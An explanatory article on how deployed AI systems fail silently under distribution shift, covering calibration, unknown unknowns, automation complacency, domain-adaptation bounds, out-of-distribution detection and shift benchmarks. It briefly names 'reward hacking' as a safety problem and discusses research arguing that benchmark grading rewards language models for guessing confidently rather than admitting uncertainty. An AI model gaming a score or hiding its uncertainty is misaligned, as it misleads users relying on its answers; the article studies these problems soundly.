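# Complacency and unanticipated failure in deployed AI systems when conditions change

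## Distribution shift, unknown unknowns and complacency

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test an AI system and the data it receives in use. It can make the system much less accurate without changing how its output looks, so people may keep relying on it as before. This continued reliance is often called complacency, though the word suits people and organisations better than machines.

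The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying and prompts the oncologist to talk with high-risk patients about treatment and end-of-life wishes. Its developers trained it before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked its performance after the pandemic changed how patients used hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and hundreds of times it failed to prompt a conversation that might have prevented unnecessary chemotherapy. A routine technical check revealed the decline. Doctors could hardly have spotted it from their own screens, since they would see no prompt whether the algorithm had missed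 a high-risk patient or the patient did not need one. Such a failure, which triggers no alarm, error message or drop in confidence, is called a silent failure.

### How data change

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's record, and y for its label, the correct answer for that case. Labels often arrive late once a system is in use, and sometimes never. The training distribution p₀(x, y) gives how often each pairing of input and label occurs in the data the developers had; the deployment distribution p₁(x, y) gives the same for the data in use. Either one splits into two factors:

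p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is, given the input.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A model that detects a disease from the sound of a cough, trained on recordings from quiet hospital rooms, faces a covariate shift when people start coughing into their phones in noisy kitchens. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, even if the inputs look the same. Someone who typed "Wuhan" into a search engine probably wanted travel information in early 2019 and news of a virus a year later.

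If the groups of cases stay the same and only their proportions change, the result is a simple covariate shift, as long as the input reveals which group a case belongs to. If it does not, the most likely answer to a given input changes with the proportions, which amounts to a concept shift. Statisticians call it label shift when the answers change in frequency, as when a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

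Any of these changes can be gradual or sudden, and gradual and sudden changes can overlap. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score in the US Veterans Health Administration, therefore measures drift separately for the years before the pandemic and for its onset. A single before-and-after comparison would have mixed gradual changes in medical practice with the shock of the pandemic.

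### A worked example

Suppose a health service builds a classifier that sorts referral letters into urgent and routine. Letters from large hospitals (group A) make up 90% of the test set, and letters from rural practices (group B) make up 10%. The classifier is right on 97% of group A and 77% of group B, so its test accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. It also gives a confidence with each answer, which is the probability it assigns to being right. For simplicity, suppose this is 95% for every letter. Confidence and accuracy are then equal on the test set as a whole.

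The service then extends the classifier to the whole region, and rural practices now send half the letters. The classifier and the correct answer to each letter have not changed, but accuracy is now 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 77% = 87%, while average confidence is still 95%. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive, so here it is 8 points. If b is the share of rural letters, overconfidence in this example is 20b − 2 points, which reaches 18 when every letter is rural.

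The weakness was already present in the test results. The classifier was underconfident by 2 points on hospital letters and overconfident by 18 points on rural ones, but the test set had nine hospital letters for every rural one, so these errors cancelled in the average. If the classifier had assigned 97% confidence to hospital letters and 77% to rural ones, its average confidence would have fallen to 87% along with its accuracy when the mix of letters changed.

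Anyone who knew the new mix in advance could have predicted the drop without new labels by using importance weighting. This method weights each test case by p₁(x)/p₀(x), so each hospital letter counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and each rural letter counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. The reweighted accuracy is 87%. This estimate is noisier than the unweighted one, because in a test set of 1,000 letters the 100 rural ones would carry half the total weight.

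In an example of concept shift, the mix stays at the original 90/10 but the rule changes. The service widens its definition of "urgent", so some letters that would have been routine last month are now urgent. Suppose accuracy on group A falls to 88% as a result, while accuracy on group B stays at 77%.

| Situation | Share of group B | Right on A | Right on B | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
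|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 97% | 77% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| New mix, same definition | 50% | 97% | 77% | 87% | 95% | 8 points |
| Same mix, new definition | 10% | 88% | 77% | 86.9% | 95% | 8.1 points |

The rural expansion and the new definition do almost identical damage, but they are detected in different ways. A clerk who counted where letters came from would have noticed the rural expansion. Counting letters would not reveal the new definition, because the letters have not changed, and neither has any confidence score the classifier computes from the letter alone. Detecting it requires fresh labels or someone who remembers that the definition changed.

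### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is a separate quality: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

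The referral classifier is well calibrated on its test set, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because a constant confidence of 95% can't distinguish the letters it got right from those it got wrong. A system can also rank its answers well and be poorly calibrated. For example, a system might give three right answers at confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. Average confidence is 70% and the success rate is 60%, so the system is overconfident by 10 points. Halving every confidence would make it underconfident by 25 points without changing the ranking or the AUROC.

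This matters because evaluators often report the AUROC alone. In medicine the AUROC usually measures how well a score ranks patients with a disease above patients without it, and there too it can hold steady while decisions get worse. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a Google system for reading mammograms at 12 screening sites in London, where its output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the system's threshold, the score above which it would call a woman back for further tests, on data from about 2016. In live use over the winter of 2023–24, the AUROC per breast was 0.98, the same as in the older data. But at the two services that ran the sites, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

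After about two weeks, the researchers moved the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so they had to use the recall rate as a proxy for labels. They suspect a combination of causes, including newer imaging machines and human readers who had become less likely to recall patients.

The AUROC can be falsely reassuring, especially when the event being predicted is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* covers models that predict death after surgery, which occurred in about 1% of patients at the one hospital studied. During the pandemic, the AUROC of one family of models barely changed, but the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms became drastically worse. With about 99 survivors for every death, a model can rank nearly all survivors correctly and still raise many false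 alarms for each correct one.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A common safeguard is to send doubtful cases to a person. For example, the health service might have a nurse read every letter on which the classifier's confidence is below 80%. The nurse catches known unknowns, which are errors the model makes at low confidence, but never sees the errors it makes at high confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call these high-confidence errors unknown unknowns and credit the distinction to Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015).

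Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. A standard way to improve a classifier is to collect more labels for the cases it is least sure about, but this will not find the error. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, report the same problem in software that predicts how students on online courses will do, where a confident wrong forecast can lead an instructor not to help a struggling student.

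Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that unknown unknowns of this origin cluster. The model misclassifies all the white dogs because its training data lacked that particular kind of example. Errors also cluster in the referral example. In testing, there were 50 errors per 1,000 letters, 27 in group A and 23 in group B, the rural group. At the 50/50 mix there are 130 errors per 1,000, of which 115 are rural. Clustering helps people search for errors, since one confirmed error points to similar cases, but it also means that a shift toward the affected inputs produces a run of confident errors instead of scattered ones.

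Their definition depends only on the model's output, but for safety it also matters whether anyone had foreseen the error. A developer who knows that the classifier is weak on rural letters can send them all to the nurse, however confident its predictions are. A fuller definition of an unknown unknown is therefore a high-confidence mistake of a kind that nobody responsible had listed as possible.

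### Who can be complacent

Complacency, in the ordinary sense, requires someone who could have checked and did not. Automation complacency occurs when people who have found an automated system reliable check it less. The term comes from aviation, where crews and controllers had assumed that all was well shortly before an accident. Laboratory experiments have since reproduced the effect. Automation bias is the related fault of following a system's advice despite available evidence against it. A nurse who stops opening letters that a classifier has marked routine is complacent. She shows automation bias if she opens one, reads about a suspicious lump and leaves it marked routine because the classifier put it there.

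Checking less is reasonable when a system is reliable, because attention is scarce and a reliable system needs less of it, but it also makes a change harder to notice. Suppose the nurse checks 20 letters a day. Over ten working days she would expect to find about 10 errors at the tested error rate of 5%, and about 26 at the 13% rate that follows the rural expansion, a difference she could hardly overlook. If months of good results have led her to check only 2 a day, she would expect about 1 error or about 3 over the same period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would now need 100 working days to check as many letters as she used to check in ten.

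Organisational complacency occurs when a developer or operator relies on past good results instead of looking for new ways the system could fail. Parikh, the oncologist who led the Pennsylvania study, told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor how their products perform. This is one expert's impression rather than a count, but it implies that the Pennsylvania decline is known only because someone there checked.

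Even when correct answers are available, people may not act on them. Google Flu Trends estimated the level of influenza in the United States from web searches. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the service was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated. Google had built the service to predict the CDC's reports, so it continued to have correct answers to compare with its predictions. Yet the model, which Google had last revised in 2009, overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

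People who call a model complacent are using an analogy for overconfidence that does not fall when conditions change. A classifier has no vigilance to relax; it computes a confidence from each input by a rule fixed in training. "Overconfidence" is the better word because the remedies differ. A warning or a change of routine may restore a nurse's attention, but with a model, somebody has to change the training data, the way it computes confidence, or the rule for handing cases to a person.

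### Distribution shift as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to make distribution shift a standard topic in AI safety, though machine learning researchers had already studied it for years. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier debate about AI risk as hypothetical and speculative, and argued for grounding it in real machine learning research. The paper lists five problems that could cause accidents: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (scoring well by a trick that defeats the purpose), oversight that takes too many resources to apply often, dangerous exploration, and distribution shift.

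The first two arise from a badly chosen stated objective, the measure that a system is trained, tuned or instructed to do well on. Under distribution shift, a system can fail even when its objective is entirely correct, because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen, or because the model could not represent the true pattern.

Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a model facing a new distribution. It should often perform well, and when it performs badly there should be a signal of this, ideally followed by cautious action or a request for human help. They note that importance weighting and related methods depend on the covariate shift assumption, which they call very strong and untestable, so a safety case built on it could fail silently. They deliberately offer little evidence. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make highly confident errors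 on noisy ones, but they give no measurements. Their main illustration is an imaginary cleaning robot that has never encountered pets and tries to wash the ones in an office with soap.

AI safety research has continued to treat distribution shift as a problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes it among its problems. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) links specific causes of shift to specific safety concerns, on the view that methods from one field can be used in the other.

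Evidence on how such failures arise and why they go unnoticed comes from mathematical theory, benchmark experiments that change the data a model receives, trials of methods for detecting errors without labels, and tests in which AI models predict their own success. It also comes from experiments with people who supervise reliable automation, field studies of deployed systems, accident investigations, and reports by practitioners and regulators.

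## What theory says about foreseeing failure

Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to minimize its average loss on the training examples. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log p̂(y | x), where p̂(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 95%, the loss is 0.05. If it is 1%, the loss is 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

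Training a model to minimise its average loss pushes it towards calibration on its training data. If the answers it gave at 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time on those data, lowering their confidence would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument for language models. It shows that a simple measure of miscalibration at one probability threshold equals the rate at which the loss would change if one scaled all the probabilities above that threshold up or down. That rate is zero at a minimum of the loss.

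The training loss is an average over only the training examples, so an input of a kind that never occurs among them has no effect on it. Two models can therefore have exactly the same training loss while one assigns 10% confidence to its prediction for such an input and the other assigns 99.9%. That confidence depends on the model's architecture and the details of its training, which developers rarely choose with such inputs in mind.

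### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analysed how ReLU networks, a very common family of neural networks, behave far from their training data. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score for each class (its logit) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

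Multiplying almost any input x by a growing number a moves it along a ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, every logit changes linearly with a, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence in the top class tends to 1.

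If the logits of two classes differ by 0.5a, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5a)). It rises from 0.62 at a = 1 to 0.92 at a = 5 and 0.993 at a = 10, even though the input has not become any more typical of the class.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature", a common fix for overconfidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly as a grows. With a temperature of 2, the confidence in the example reaches 0.993 at a = 20 instead of a = 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the inputs that cause the problem have high confidence.

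Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot grow without limit. They therefore tested images of random noise, scaling them up until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the median scaling factor needed was 8.1. When they then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network still classified 99.9% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

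Some classifiers have low confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from all of them. With K classes, the confidence of such a network tends to 1/K, the lowest possible value. Training can also affect this confidence. The researchers added noise images to the training data, searched near each image for the variant that the network classified with the highest confidence, and penalised that confidence. The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network changed as follows.

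| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Normal training | Training with penalised noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The extra training lowered confidence on noise to the minimum possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy on the original task. It made no difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects, the test images that most resembled the training data. A deployed system is more likely to receive unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data, such as rural referral letters, than to receive noise.

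### A bound on error after a shift

Another line of theory asks how much a classifier's error can rise when it moves from a source domain S, where it was trained, to a target domain T, where people use it. The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h in a class H of possible classifiers, and leaving aside the error from finite samples,

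ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate in the source domain, which its developers can measure on their test set.

The term d(S, T) is a divergence, which measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. It counts only differences that matter to the class H, because it is twice the largest change, between the domains, in how often two classifiers in H disagree. Developers can estimate it without labels by training a second classifier on inputs from both domains to tell which domain each input came from. The estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of the second classifier's error rates on the two domains), so it is 0 if that classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right.

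In the referral-letter example, rural practices sent 10% of the letters in the test set and 50% after the expansion. The best rule for telling new letters from old ones is to call the rural ones new. This rule is wrong on 10% of the old letters and 50% of the new ones, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The classifier's source error was 5%, and half the divergence is 40%, so the bound on its new error rate is 5% + 40% + λ, compared with an actual rate of 13%.

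The bound is even looser once the error from finite samples is added back. That error depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of only 10, 10,000 unlabelled letters from each domain and 95% certainty, it adds another 57 percentage points. The total then exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the size of the target error. The bound is useful because it shows what that error depends on.

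The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and good performance in the source does not indicate good performance in the target. Computing λ requires a classifier's target error, which requires target labels, so nobody can estimate λ from inputs alone.

In the other version of the referral example, the health service widened its definition of "urgent". The letters were the same as before, so the divergence is zero, yet the error rate rose from 5% to 13.1%. For the bound to hold, λ must account for the whole increase, so it must be at least 8.1%. λ is large because a letter that was routine under the old definition and is urgent under the new one has two different correct labels, and any single classifier gets it wrong in one of the two domains.

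Researchers often assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues call this the most relevant case for adapting a classifier to a new domain. The assumption is plausible for a task such as tagging parts of speech, because grammar is much the same in different kinds of text. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring λ. One popular method trains a network to represent inputs so that the two domains become indistinguishable. Developers can see that this reduces the divergence, but they can't see how it changes λ. Some later bounds replace λ with other terms. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one based on how often the correct labelling rule of one domain would be wrong in the other, but calculating it also requires labels from both domains.

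### Two worlds with the same inputs

A simple argument shows that the difficulty is not specific to this bound. The health service could receive exactly the same mix of letters in two worlds, one with the old definition of "urgent" and one with the new. A monitor is any procedure that decides whether to raise an alarm using only the letters and what the classifier computes from them, including its confidence.

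Since the letters have the same distribution in both worlds, the monitor raises an alarm equally often in both. If its designers set it to give a false alarm on 1% of days under the old definition, it will also raise an alarm on 1% of days under the new one. A more sensitive setting increases both rates equally. The monitor's AUROC for telling the worlds apart is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever its design, and neither a larger model nor more unlabelled letters can improve it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) similarly concludes from the bound that adapting a classifier to the new domain may not succeed even when the divergence between the inputs is zero.

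Such pure cases may be rare, because a change in the correct answers usually leaves some trace in the inputs. When the meaning of a search for "Wuhan" changed in early 2020, for example, a surge in such searches would have been a clue. Monitors can be useful because they can detect these traces, but they rely on a link between the traces and the errors. A surge in searches can also follow a popular television programme, without any change in the correct answers.

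Labels distinguish the two worlds. If a clinician labels 100 randomly chosen letters under the current definition, she should find about 5 errors in one world and 13 in the other.

One can also break the tie with an assumption that excludes one of the worlds, usually covariate shift. Mohri's lecture slides on domain adaptation describe a version in which the labelling rule is the same in both domains and every input that can occur in the source can also occur in the target. Importance weighting needs the reverse as well: every input that can occur in the target must have been possible in the source. Otherwise the weight p₁(x)/p₀(x) has a zero in the denominator. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) shows that, if the labelling rule is unchanged, one can bound how far a classifier trained with importance weights falls short of the best possible classifier for the target.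 The bound depends on the distance between the input distributions, the sample size and the complexity of the classifier, none of which requires target labels. The two-worlds argument shows why Amodei and colleagues called the covariate shift assumption untestable.

### Recognising inputs of an unknown kind

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the narrower task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a system knows, such as an invoice filed among referral letters. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in principle. They call the task learnable for a given family of situations if some algorithm, trained only on examples of the known classes, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance in every situation in the family as its training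 data grow.

No system can learn to accept known kinds of input and reject unknown ones in every possible situation. In some situations the two kinds overlap, so the same input could be either, and any rule for accepting or rejecting it will be wrong for one kind. The best choice depends on how common unknown inputs are, which a system cannot learn from training data that contain only known inputs.

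Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, the task can remain unlearnable if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a task is learnable.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable. When known and unknown inputs do not overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this alone is little reason to expect success. In the more practical case where developers have a limited number of fixed datasets, detection is learnable if and only if a single classifier can come close to the best performance on both the known data and every kind of unknown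 data under consideration. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Hein and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their extra training worked on noise and failed on photographs of similar objects.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that this theory is much more pessimistic than practice, where detection works reasonably well. They trace part of the gap to Fang and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a single rate of improvement that holds for every situation in the family. If the amount of data needed can differ between situations, several of the negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri supply algorithms for the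 learnable cases. But this gives an operator a weaker guarantee, because the operator may not know which situation applies and therefore how much data is enough.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The same question takes a different form for language models because they can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues ask why the models so often state falsehoods confidently instead, and analyze training in two stages.

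In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid. The rate of false output is roughly at least twice the error rate on that judgement. A model cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, if it has not seen them. For such facts, the rate of false output should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

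This is a rare case in which developers could foresee an error rate from the training data alone, though not which answers will be wrong. After subtracting several corrections, the exact theorem guarantees a minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model in the birthday example of about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

The theory also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts anything in the distribution of documents as a fact, with no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if it can produce a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A statement that was true when the documents were written but has since become false would not count as an error. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it also assumes error-free training data,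 so its bound covers missing knowledge but not concept shift.

In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

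They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. With no penalty it would expect +0.6 points from the same answer.

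| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Expected score of answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in several national examinations and specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests cannot outweigh the many mainstream ones that reward guessing, so the mainstream tests have to change. They also want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering, because the right level of caution depends on it.

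Kalai and colleagues dispute the view that hallucination is inevitable, which would make better grading pointless. They point out that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They also argue that giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because a test that rewards guessing still does so when the search finds nothing.

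It is less clear how much the grading of benchmarks contributes to the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score, but not that developers' use of these benchmarks makes deployed models guess. For that claim they rely on their survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect.

Their rule also requires the model to have a good estimate of p. Suppose that conditions change and a model assigns 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time. At t = 0.75, it would answer because it expects to gain 0.2 points per question, but it would lose 0.6 on average. Better grading removes an incentive to hide uncertainty, but it cannot correct overconfidence. Measuring how much language models overestimate their own success is therefore as important as the scoring rule.

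Abstention also depends on discrimination. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain when unsure, Rabanser (2025) compares such models with an ideal one that always withholds its wrong answers first. He separates the shortfall into five sources of error and explains why calibration alone cannot correct a bad ranking. The referral classifier is an extreme case because it assigned 95% confidence to every letter, so it would answer every letter at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.97.

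### What clean tests can rule out

Developers who cannot predict failures from theory can still test for them, and can put an upper bound on the failure rate even if no test fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. By this "rule of three", the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for samples of more than 30, as a warning against treating an operation as safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

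After 3,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible. At a million uses a day, that means up to 1,000 failures a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to bring that limit down to one failure a day.

The limit is not a best guess, and some statisticians think it is misleading. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic, especially when people combine several risks. Suppose a system has two parts and each has passed 3,000 independent tests. Adding the two limits gives a combined limit of 2 in 1,000. But if the combined failure rate were that high, the chance of both parts passing every test would be about 0.25%. The correct 95% limit for the combined failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000.

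*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends stating what one already knows as a prior probability distribution and updating it with the test results. When the tests produce no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 3,000 clean tests is about 1 in 3,000, or 333 failures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to assume little, gives about 167. Such estimates are more useful for planning a budget than the upper limit from the rule of three, which is the right tool for deciding whether the tests have ruled out a dangerous failure rate.

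Both approaches assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases. The system has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If a change in conditions then raises the share of such inputs to 5%, a system that handles a million inputs a day will fail 50,000 times a day, which is 50 times the limit that the rule of three gave. The calculation was correct for the conditions under which the developer tested the system, but more tests under those conditions would not have made it apply to the new ones.

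### What the theorems leave possible

Most of these results concern guarantees, which must cover the worst case. Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works in every situation within a broad family, but a given detector may still work well in a particular hospital. The two-worlds argument applies only if the correct answers could realistically change. Practical monitors rely on additional assumptions about how conditions change, and experiments can show how often those assumptions hold.

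A small number of fresh labels can also help considerably. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted average of the target error, with weight α, and the source error, with weight 1 − α. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d(S, T) + λ). With α = 0.8, the divergence and the unobservable λ therefore count for only a fifth as much as in training on source data alone. However, the measured error is noisier, because most of the weight now rests on the few target cases that have been labelled.

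## Benchmark experiments on accuracy and confidence when data change

Theory doesn't establish how often or how badly classifiers fail when their data change, so researchers study this with shift benchmarks. They collect labelled data from several settings, such as hospitals, cameras, regions or years, then train a model on some settings and test it on the rest. Because they have the correct answers for every setting, they can measure a drop in accuracy that an operator without labels would miss.

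Other benchmarks use artificial changes. For example, experimenters blur or darken ordinary test images, which lets them control the severity of the change while the correct answers stay the same.

### Confidence on corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of computing confidence as data become less like the training set. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements, and simulated change by replacing some of the categories in its input with random ones.

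Their main measure of calibration was expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across buckets of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. The referral classifier's answers all fall into one bucket, so its calibration error rises from 0 to 8 points after the rural expansion. Unlike a measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error also counts underconfidence as an error.

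Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased, with every method the researchers used. The table lists the median calibration error across the altered test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the test sets exceeded. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
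| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

In temperature scaling, developers choose a temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data from the familiar setting. The method worked well on such data and under mild corruption, but its advantage shrank as corruption grew. On the advertisement data, it did worse than no correction. Good calibration on an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after the data change.

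Of the methods tested, the ensemble did best on heavily corrupted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues trained its ten networks on the same data from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. In an ensemble of five, for example, if three networks give an answer a probability of 99% and two give it 1%, the average is about 60%, even though each network's probability is close to 0 or 100%. If all five give the same wrong answer a probability of 99%, the average is also 99%.

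Doubling the width of a single network did not bring the same benefit, so the ensemble's advantage was not due simply to its size. Five networks achieved most of the gain but took about five times as much computation to run as one. Rabanser proposes an alternative that needs less computation for deciding when a model should abstain. It combines the predictions of versions of one network saved during training.

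Even ensembles made many errors with high confidence. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of DNA from those classes and 60 others. With the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right, so a rule that accepted all of those answers would have been wrong more than a third of the time. The exact figure depends on the mixture, because every answer about an unfamiliar class is necessarily wrong.

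### From familiar settings to new ones

A model that handles blurred photographs, which are convenient to study, may still fail when another hospital uses it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore worked with specialists in each field to assemble *WILDS*, ten datasets with changes that occur in practice. In some, the test data come from settings absent from training. In others, the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The referral service's rural expansion is a change of the second kind.

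| Task | Change | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in field images | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Recognising toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
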